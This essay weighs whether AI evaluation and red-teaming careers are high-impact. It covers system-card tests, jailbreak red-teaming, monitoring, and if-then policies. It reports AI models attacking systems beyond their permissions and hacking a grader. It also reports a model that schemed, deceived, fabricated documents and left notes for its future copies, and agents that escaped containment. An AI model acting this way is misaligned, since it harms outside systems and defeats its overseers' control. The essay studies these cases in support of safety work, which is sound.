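# Whether evaluation and red-teaming are high-impact careers for people motivated by AI safety

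## What do evaluators and red-teamers do, and what makes a job high-impact?

AI evaluation is the systematic measurement of what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Red-teaming is a type of evaluation in which people deliberately try to make a system or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can fix the faults they find. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy. In AI safety, both terms mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and very large-scale harms, such as a model helping with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, or acting against the people who run it.

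Many people who want to reduce catastrophic risk from AI choose this work, though they disagree about how much it achieves. It attracts them because test results inform major decisions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists decisions about whether to release a model, which safeguards to use with it, and what to prioritize in the next round of safety training. But Anthropic is a developer describing its own practice, and a result can inform a decision without changing it.

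Organizations use the term "red-teaming" somewhat differently. OpenAI mostly uses it for attacks on a model's safeguards, while Apollo Research, which specializes in testing for deception, uses it for any active search for a particular capability. Apollo also separates a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (how likely it is to do it across different situations), and says red-teaming can show that a capability exists but not how often it would appear in normal use.

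### One model, from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a good example because the accompanying safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes all but one of the main kinds of test in detail.

OpenAI required a set of "blocking" alignment evaluations and a period of restricted use before releasing the model more widely to its own staff as a coding agent. It also ran automated monitors over the model's reasoning during training and evaluation, with a security response for anything high-risk.

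Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, here mainly things that could cause serious harm. An evaluator needs tasks with checkable answers, a human score to compare against, and a version of the model that performs at its best. To get that performance, evaluators improve the prompts, add tools, or train the model further, a process they call elicitation. Even then, OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

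One of the biology tests consisted of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Thirty-six experts averaged 22.1% on it. OpenAI drew its warning line at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and Astra got 55.78%. (Astra refuses some questions of this kind. Counting every refusal as a correct answer, which is the cautious assumption, takes the score to 63.11%.)

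The end result is a classification. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a High level in biology for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Its Critical level covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra met the threshold on three of the four High tests and none of the four Critical tests, so OpenAI classified it as High.

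In a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas or direction. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Based on evidence like this, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and tightened its safeguards both inside the company and for customers.

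Propensity evaluations measure what a model does when it has a choice. The evaluator gives the model an opportunity to misbehave and counts how often the model takes it. OpenAI took very hard hacking exercises, in which the model has to capture a hidden "flag", and planted an easier decoy flag in a part of the surrounding system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra, a later model, never did.

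The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a similar test and got a worse result. In its simulations, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as offering harmful code to an open-source project. When the testers reworded the rules to exclude the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. The Institute cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which may weaken the result as evidence about real use. Still, OpenAI's zero alone would have given a better impression of the model than the two tests together support. Apollo had three days to test Astra and found low rates of misbehavior, but it declined to draw strong conclusions from them, partly because Astra's reasoning so often mentioned being in a test.

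Company teams can also rerun tasks from real use, because they hold the records. OpenAI reran 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions on both models, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the limits of simulations like this, fixed tests and adversarial auditing. Training teams use propensity results to decide what to correct next, and the people who approve a release also read them.

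In safeguard red-teaming, attackers are given time to search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The model's protections are switched on, and a policy defines what they should block. For Astra, OpenAI gave four private firms a special interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had stopped each attempt. Testers who got through submitted the full transcript so that engineers could reproduce the attack and fix the weakness. OpenAI rated each jailbreak first by how much it unlocked of what the policy prohibits, and then by how much of the model's ability survived, since some jailbreaks leave a model too impaired to be useful.

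The four firms found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI had the advantage of seeing the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, and it found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits. It added mitigations in response. Much of that search was automated, and one measured portion used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

In the remaining kind of test, the human uplift study, researchers give one group an AI model and another group existing tools such as internet search, set both the same task, and compare how well they do. The task has to be a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the results indicate what level of capability should cause concern, and that cheaper automated tests can then track that level. So the main readers are the people who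 set thresholds in companies and governments. Astra's release relied on earlier laboratory studies of this kind, and OpenAI acknowledged that further ones might change its biology classification.

Uplift studies are also slow. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests that add manual work and some expert red-teaming take one to two weeks to run. Full expert red-teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks, which is a long time for a company with a planned launch date.

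None of these testers decides whether the model is released. At OpenAI, an internal report on the safeguards went to the Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation. The leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. The public summary left out the details that could help an attacker.

A developer can also restrict a release instead of simply approving or blocking it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic says it can release Fable to everyone because of its strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. A red-teamer who broke Fable's safeguards would undermine the stated reason for its general release, and so would be in a better position to have an impact than one with an alarming result that no decision depends on.

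### The daily work and the employers

Producing a single percentage in an evaluation takes a lot of ordinary experimental work. Apollo Research says it starts with a threat model, an account of how some behavior would lead to harm. It then builds varied scenarios, reruns them with different wording, and looks for other explanations of the result. In an early study of deception, its researchers let a model write out its reasoning on a scratchpad. They worried that the scratchpad might be leading the model to play a deceptive character, so they compared its behavior with and without one.

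Other evaluators study the tests themselves. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical method from psychological testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. On several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit the model were enough to test it, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%.

Teams inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic see a model first and have the deepest access to it. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organization within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US government set up its counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

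Independent groups also evaluate models. Apollo focuses on whether models deceive people or evade human control. METR (2026), a California nonprofit, measures how much work models can do unaided, including AI research. It tested Claude Mythos 5.2 through the model's programming interface, with some information from Anthropic, and recorded its observations on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the model's release. SecureBio covers biology, and the security lab Irregular covers hacking. Gray Swan publishes safety results on dozens of models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, drawing partly on public red-teaming competitions it runs.

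Outside testing is growing, but companies decide what outsiders can test. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with third parties. In the same month, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left the UK institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time.

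### A yardstick for impact

Suppose someone has an offer of one of these jobs and wants to know how much good to expect from it. A workable answer multiplies three quantities and subtracts a fourth:

$$\text{expected impact} = p \times H \times s - d$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the person's findings change a decision, $H$ is the harm that the changed decision avoids, $s$ is the share of this benefit that would not have happened without the person, and $d$ is any harm that the work itself does. A job produces many findings, so the total benefit is the sum of $pHs$ over all of them. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula is still useful because $p$, $H$ and $s$ are multiplied together, so if any one of them is close to zero, the benefit is too.

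Astra's test results give a rough sense of $p$. OpenAI had already classed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biology, so Astra's scores on the High tests did not change the classification. In cybersecurity, Astra moved up a level and the safeguards changed. Smaller changes also count, such as a patch that follows a jailbreak report. But a test's $p$ is zero if none of its plausible results would lead anyone to act differently, however good the science. Findings can also have slower effects through regulation or public opinion, and $p$ should include those.

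$H$ varies enormously between decisions. Fixing a vulnerability that lets a user extract an insult is worth little, but fixing one that lets a user get repeated, tailored help with a pathogen could be worth a great deal, even if it was unlikely that anyone would have used it.

The share $s$ accounts for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. Calling an ambulance might save a life on an empty road at night, but on a busy street another passer-by would probably have called within a minute. Similarly, an employer that loses one candidate usually hires the next, and two teams may find the same flaw. Four firms and OpenAI's own automated attackers were all looking for jailbreaks in Astra, so if one had missed a jailbreak, another might have found it a little later. The UK institute's hacking simulation looks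 harder to replace, because OpenAI's nearest equivalent had found nothing wrong.

Marginal value, which people often confuse with average value, is the good that one more person or one more dollar would do. A restaurant with no cook needs one to serve meals, but a ninth cook in a kitchen with four stoves would mostly get in the way. Similarly, evaluation could have done a lot of good as a field even if the next hire would add little. A team could also have money and access to models but lack the right people, in which case the right hire would add a lot. One way to tell these cases apart may be to look at what limits the work. Apollo had three days with Astra, and if time with the model was the main constraint, an extra week would have helped more than an extra tester.

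Personal fit is how well a person would do the job, compared with others who might take it and with the other things that person could do. A virologist who has seen many experiments fail can write test questions that a software engineer can't, but may be mediocre at breaking classifiers. Good fit raises $p$, because sound tests and clear reports are more likely to persuade the decision-maker. It also raises $s$, because the runner-up would have done worse.

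People tend to forget $d$. Red-teamers produce working attacks, and if these leak, the people red-teamers hope to stop could use them. This is why OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into. A test can also make a risky release look safer than it is. Even a good total doesn't settle the choice of career, which depends on how that total compares with the totals for the other jobs the person could get.

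## Why do some people see evaluations as the basis of AI safety governance?

Supporters of evaluation think most rules about dangerous AI will need someone to measure how dangerous a given model is. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made this case early. Its 21 authors, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, called evaluation "critical governance infrastructure" and compared it to the safety assessments behind food, drugs, cars and airliners. They wanted test results to guide decisions about whether to train or release a model, how tightly to secure it, and what to tell outsiders. They also called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

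### Thresholds need measurements

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular precaution if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the precaution isn't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist expertise. The "tripwire" is a model whose advice could give this person, say, a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer could offer such a model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

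Someone then has to find out whether a model has reached the tripwire. Evaluators use substitutes for the ideal experiment, which is impossible because it would mean asking volunteers to build and release a weapon. They can run human uplift studies on harmless stand-in tasks. They can also have a human expert play a future model over Slack, and build quicker tests from the conversations. Most often they give the model a task strictly easier than the tripwire task, such as answering biology questions. If the model does badly, the developer can carry on, because the model probably couldn't coach a novice through the whole project, but a model that does well needs a harder test. The developer can also leave a buffer by starting the precautions when a model gets close to the tripwire.

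The precautions need testing too. Karnofsky suggests that red-teamers certify a safeguard only after they have tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model with the safeguard in place. Capability evaluators decide whether the "if" applies, and red-teamers decide whether the developer has met the "then". These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can accept the same one. Someone who thinks it is decades away expects the commitment to require little beyond testing until then.

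Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how a company can tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. One threshold is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For models that cross it, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers that screen for dangerous content, controls on which trusted users get exemptions, continual red-teaming and bug bounties, and security against theft.

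Another threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81. Anyone applying this rule would first have to measure the normal rate.

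But the policy is looser than Karnofsky's example. Anthropic separates its own plans, which apply regardless of what competitors do, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It had already run into this problem in February, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below its AI research threshold at the time, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A test result at Anthropic is now less like a tripwire and more like one piece of evidence in a written argument for safety. The company still needs evaluations, but evaluators probably have less leverage because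 it can weigh a bad result against other evidence.

Legislators have adopted the same approach. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks, and reports that these frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Governments can act without a public threshold. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. That may stop a dangerous model, but developers can't know in advance what would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats companies alike.

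Some proponents now want limits based on measurements to apply to the speed of AI development as well as to releases. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies adopt common limits that depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks, including that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

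In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep any such promises. These evaluators would be third-party testers with ongoing access similar to an employee's.

All of these plans depend on good enough measurements. The funder Open Philanthropy agreed that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and warned that capability evaluations were not on track to support those commitments.

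### More than one attempt at alignment

Evaluation could also change how researchers solve the alignment problem. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) says that adequate tests would turn alignment from a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. Suppose a company has trained a model capable of causing a catastrophe but doesn't know whether the model has the aims the company intended. If the company can only find out by releasing the model, it has to get alignment right the first time. With a reliable test, it can discover a failure before release, change the training and try again. It also learns which alignment techniques work on dangerously capable models.

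The test doesn't have to be perfect. Let $m$ be the chance that an attempt at training produces a misaligned model, and $c$ the chance that the test catches such a model. If the company retrains after every catch, releases the first model that passes, and never gets a false alarm, the chance that it releases a misaligned model is

$$\frac{m(1-c)}{1-mc}$$

With $m = 0.3$ and $c = 0.8$, that is about 8%, compared with 30% for a company that does no testing. However, the formula assumes that $c$ stays the same across attempts, which is doubtful. Apollo warns that the models that pass every test may be especially good at deception. If the test catches only 20% of the misaligned models that come out of retraining, the overall risk rises to about 12%. For a company that has already retrained once, the risk is about 26%. That is little better than with no testing, but the company may feel much safer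 than it is.

The company's response to a bad result therefore matters a lot. Shevlane and colleagues recommended working out why the problem arose, changing the data or training methods, or training a smaller model instead. They wanted changes that address the cause, since a company can easily improve a model's score without improving the model. They also wanted evaluators to test smaller models before a big training run and to keep testing during it. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) adds that a company should seek an audit before giving a model new opportunities to act, such as internet access.

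Apollo acknowledged that its argument assumes a model can't escape during training, before evaluators test it, and that no sudden jump in ability will let a model fool every test at once. Apollo also conceded that evaluators may be able to tell a company that a model is unsafe without being able to tell it how to fix the problem, in which case a second attempt is only very useful if someone has a better method to try.

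### Evidence that persuades

Someone who dismisses a theoretical argument about AI risk may take a demonstration more seriously. Apollo suggested showing that a model has superhuman hacking skills or can manipulate its users to get substantial amounts of money, which it thought might convince developers, policymakers and the public to support safety rules or a slower pace. Shevlane and colleagues proposed videos and interactive demonstrations, with the formal results as supporting evidence, and said that some tests should make sense to people with little technical knowledge.

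Amodei's change of mind gives this argument some support. He thought the proposals in 2023 to pause AI made little sense, but in September 2026 he called for slower progress. One of his two reasons was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. (His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.)

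This is good evidence that a concrete event can persuade someone when years of argument about slowing down had not. It is weaker evidence for evaluation, because the event was an accident and Amodei had already been working on AI risk for a decade. Still, evaluators helped explain the event, and Amodei links to METR's investigation when describing the swarm's behavior. People might learn a similar lesson from a planned demonstration before anyone gets hurt, but they may also find it easier to dismiss as artificial.

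Demonstrations can also do harm. Shevlane and colleagues worried that publishing a dangerous result could encourage others to pursue the same capability, and cited the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. A competitor that learns it is behind may also cut its testing short to catch up. They suggested that developers tell one another about alignment problems promptly, but report dangerous capabilities only once a model passes a high threshold, and withhold the details until the model is released.

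### Tests and testers before laws

A law requiring a safety test achieves nothing if nobody has developed the test or trained people to run it. Karnofsky therefore expected companies to experiment voluntarily for a year or two before standards bodies and auditors formalized what worked and governments required it. Apollo similarly argued that having enough competent auditors would let regulators design and introduce rules quickly.

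In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate frontier models before release and independent auditors would inspect large developers every year. The law would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the proposal provision by provision and found that its main requirements depend on things that don't exist yet: an agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI), and an established body of certified assessors. The proposal also didn't define "severe risk".

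Khan was most worried that Congress could override the state laws immediately, while the tests might take years to develop. In the meantime, companies would face neither California's SB 53, which is already in force, nor a working federal replacement.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI also couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The law would therefore be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed, since CAISI would have to keep up with every frontier release. This is perhaps the most direct argument for becoming an evaluator, because a shortage of testers would mean that models came out without the government's test.

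Still, not every AI law has to wait. Khan thinks Congress could introduce transparency requirements quickly, using existing company reports and the disclosure rules in SB 53 as templates. The argument applies mainly to laws that attach consequences to test results, and American proposals are moving in that direction. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted independent testing to be mandatory and the government to be able to block or delay a release. This would cover models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators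 in what he wants from federal law.

Proponents also want evaluators to examine more than individual models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that testing models one at a time misses risks that come from how a company uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions. It proposes audits of the whole company, with four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The next, which is the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more private information so that they rely less on what the company says. The top two aren't feasible yet. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

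To get there, Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme, pilot audits and rapid growth in the number of auditors without a loss of quality. They also argue for starting early, because today's practices around access and disclosure will influence what later laws can realistically demand. If they are right, the people who negotiate access now could have an unusually lasting effect, for better or worse. Several of the authors work for evaluators such as Apollo and METR, which would gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

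### From a test to a prevented harm

In most of these arguments, a test reduces risk only if a danger exists, the test finds it, someone with authority learns of it, that person acts, and the action works. The chance of preventing harm is the product of these five probabilities, each one assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If the danger exists and every later step has an 80% chance, the test prevents the harm about 41% of the time. If the person with authority has only a 10% chance of acting, the figure falls to about 5%, and even a test that always found the danger would raise it only to 6.4%. Evaluators may therefore have more impact by improving how results reach decision-makers than by improving the test.

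Evaluators have to be able to find the danger by examining a model. Shevlane and colleagues left out risks that depend heavily on how AI interacts with politics and the economy, because tests reveal less about them. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit a small number of distinct catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many minor incidents. A model can also become dangerous after the test, for instance when someone combines it with a newly developed tool.

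Evaluators can find a danger only if they think of it in advance, get the model to show its full ability, and recognize when it behaves well because it has detected the test. Apollo acknowledged in 2023 that the methods of the time could at best prove that a model had a dangerous ability, not that it lacked one.

The result then has to reach someone who can use it, which depends on what the company lets evaluators see and report. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore can't check much of METR's reasoning. Khan suggests that companies also file a confidential, unredacted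 version of their safety reports with a regulator.

Apollo thought the law was most needed to make sure that someone acts on evaluation results. In 2023 auditors could only make recommendations, and Apollo wrote that there was little point in audits that don't lead to safer decisions. It wanted rules that tie particular results to particular actions, and it wanted regulators to be able to stop a release. It also wanted regulators to choose the auditors, since companies would tend to pick cheap and lenient ones. Apollo warned that if these conditions weren't met, auditing might not be a good use of additional people and time. Karnofsky also doubted that voluntary promises would stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

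Finally, there has to be an effective way to respond to a dangerous result. Karnofsky noted that nobody knew how to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything, and that anyone who stole a model could remove its refusals. A delay helps only if researchers use the time well. Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because he thought models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believes that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. And if one company holds back a dangerous model while a competitor releases a similar one, the harm may happen anyway, which is why Anthropic won't promise to follow its strictest recommendations unilaterally.

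## Have evaluations changed what companies and governments do?

Critics often say that evaluation has never stopped anything. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an undated essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, claims that, as far as the adviser knows, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to do anything and no model was ever "blocked, postponed or constrained" before its release. The adviser wants a ban on superintelligence and thinks evaluators draw effort away from that goal, but the claim can be checked whatever one thinks of a ban.

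Evaluations can affect a company's decisions without an outside evaluator forcing a change or delaying a release. A company can delay a model because of its own staff's tests, though that is little evidence of outside evaluators' influence. It can also act voluntarily on an outside finding, or fix a fault that an outsider found and still release on schedule. The critic seems to be nearly right that outsiders have not delayed releases, at least up to late 2026, since the clearest delay followed a company's own tests. But outsiders have changed models and safeguards several times.

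It is often hard to tell whether a finding caused a change. The evidence is strongest when the company fixes the particular fault soon after the finding and credits the tester. If the company already knew about the fault, the tester may have added very little.

### Outside findings that changed a model

Apollo Research came closest to vetoing a release in May 2025, when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic and advised against deploying it, even inside the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model it had encountered. In some runs the model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised against deployment even though it didn't think the model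 was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way.

Anthropic released a later version instead, but Apollo's findings may not have been the reason. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic as saying that the findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen. Anthropic mostly blamed a known flaw that it had not yet fixed in the version Apollo tested. The model was too willing to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts. If that is right, Anthropic would have fixed the flaw anyway and Apollo's counterfactual impact was small. The only evidence for this is Anthropic's word, though, and few companies would want to admit that an outsider had surprised them. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it strange that Anthropic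 had not asked Apollo to test the final version. A second test could have shown whether the fix dealt with everything Apollo had found.

Google provides a better counterexample. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google developed its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's rate of compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

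However, Founders Pledge gave this account while announcing a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, so it had an interest in presenting the work as a success. The figure also doesn't show how often the model still complied. A 55-point drop could be from 55% to zero or from 90% to 35%, which would leave a model that still complied about a third of the time.

Outsiders have also improved safeguards. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards to attack. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that their findings informed changes to Anthropic's defenses, though "informed" leaves the extent of their influence unclear. Anthropic later left the UK institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, so the institute had no chance to influence that model's safeguards before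 launch.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in real use, but METR has not verified this, according to a summary on the same page as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

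In all of these cases the company could act on the finding without giving up much. It wanted a model that didn't incite violence or a monitor that worked, and the testers showed it where the problems were. That makes $p$, the chance that a finding changes a decision, fairly high for this kind of work. We can't infer from these cases what a company would do if an outside finding required it to give up a launch.

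### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model in August 2026, at some cost and mostly without an outside evaluator's help. On August 7 it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this finding came from internal evaluations, and that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The framework's if-then commitment worked as its designers intended.

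The slowdown affected more than one model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained at a smaller scale and gathered more evidence of alignment. Many other research jobs were also on hold until they could meet a new security standard. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff received a top-priority alert and couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to stop the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

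But Astra's test results were only one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for all this. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. In that incident, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked outside computer systems.

The effects of the incident and the test results can be partly separated. The incident clearly caused OpenAI's immediate pause of research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. On August 7, after deciding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, clearly because of the test results. The cause of the two-week training pause is harder to determine. Earlier that week, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance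 security", which suggests that the slowdown had begun before OpenAI announced the Astra result.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had underscored the urgency. This may be true, but OpenAI had a reason to prefer this account, because a company looks more responsible if it slows down after a warning from its own tests than after an accident.

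OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the warning. Two days before the release, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI would restrict those features because of concerns about hacking. A White House official referred to the company's "plans to delay the release", but OpenAI had not given a release date, so nobody outside the company can say how long the delay was. A capability evaluation almost certainly constrained a major model here, and the critic's claim still holds only because the evaluators worked for OpenAI.

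This is good news for people considering a job on a company's internal team, but an internal evaluator's influence can shrink a great deal when the company revises its own rules. OpenAI wrote the rule that made the test result matter, and it says it will revise the framework. In February 2026, as Axios noted, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

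### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic is a better test of what outsiders can achieve, because few outside evaluators have had so much access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

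METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

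In the investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

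When METR included models from every developer, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

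Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup from AI. Its public risk report in August described the speedup as significant but below that threshold. METR read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but conceded that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

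METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the review, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

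So an outside evaluator publicly disputed a company's assessment of itself on a point that the company's own policy treats as important, which an internal team would have found much harder to do. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR thought the report had missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research before full automation. Six months later, METR reported an acceleration of roughly that kind.

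The most obvious effects so far have been on people's beliefs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR's findings had led many people to expect rapid self-improvement sooner, and he backed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. But he changed his own view only slightly, noting that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier and that people inside the companies had been saying similar things for some time. METR may have added more credibility than new information, at least for readers already following closely.

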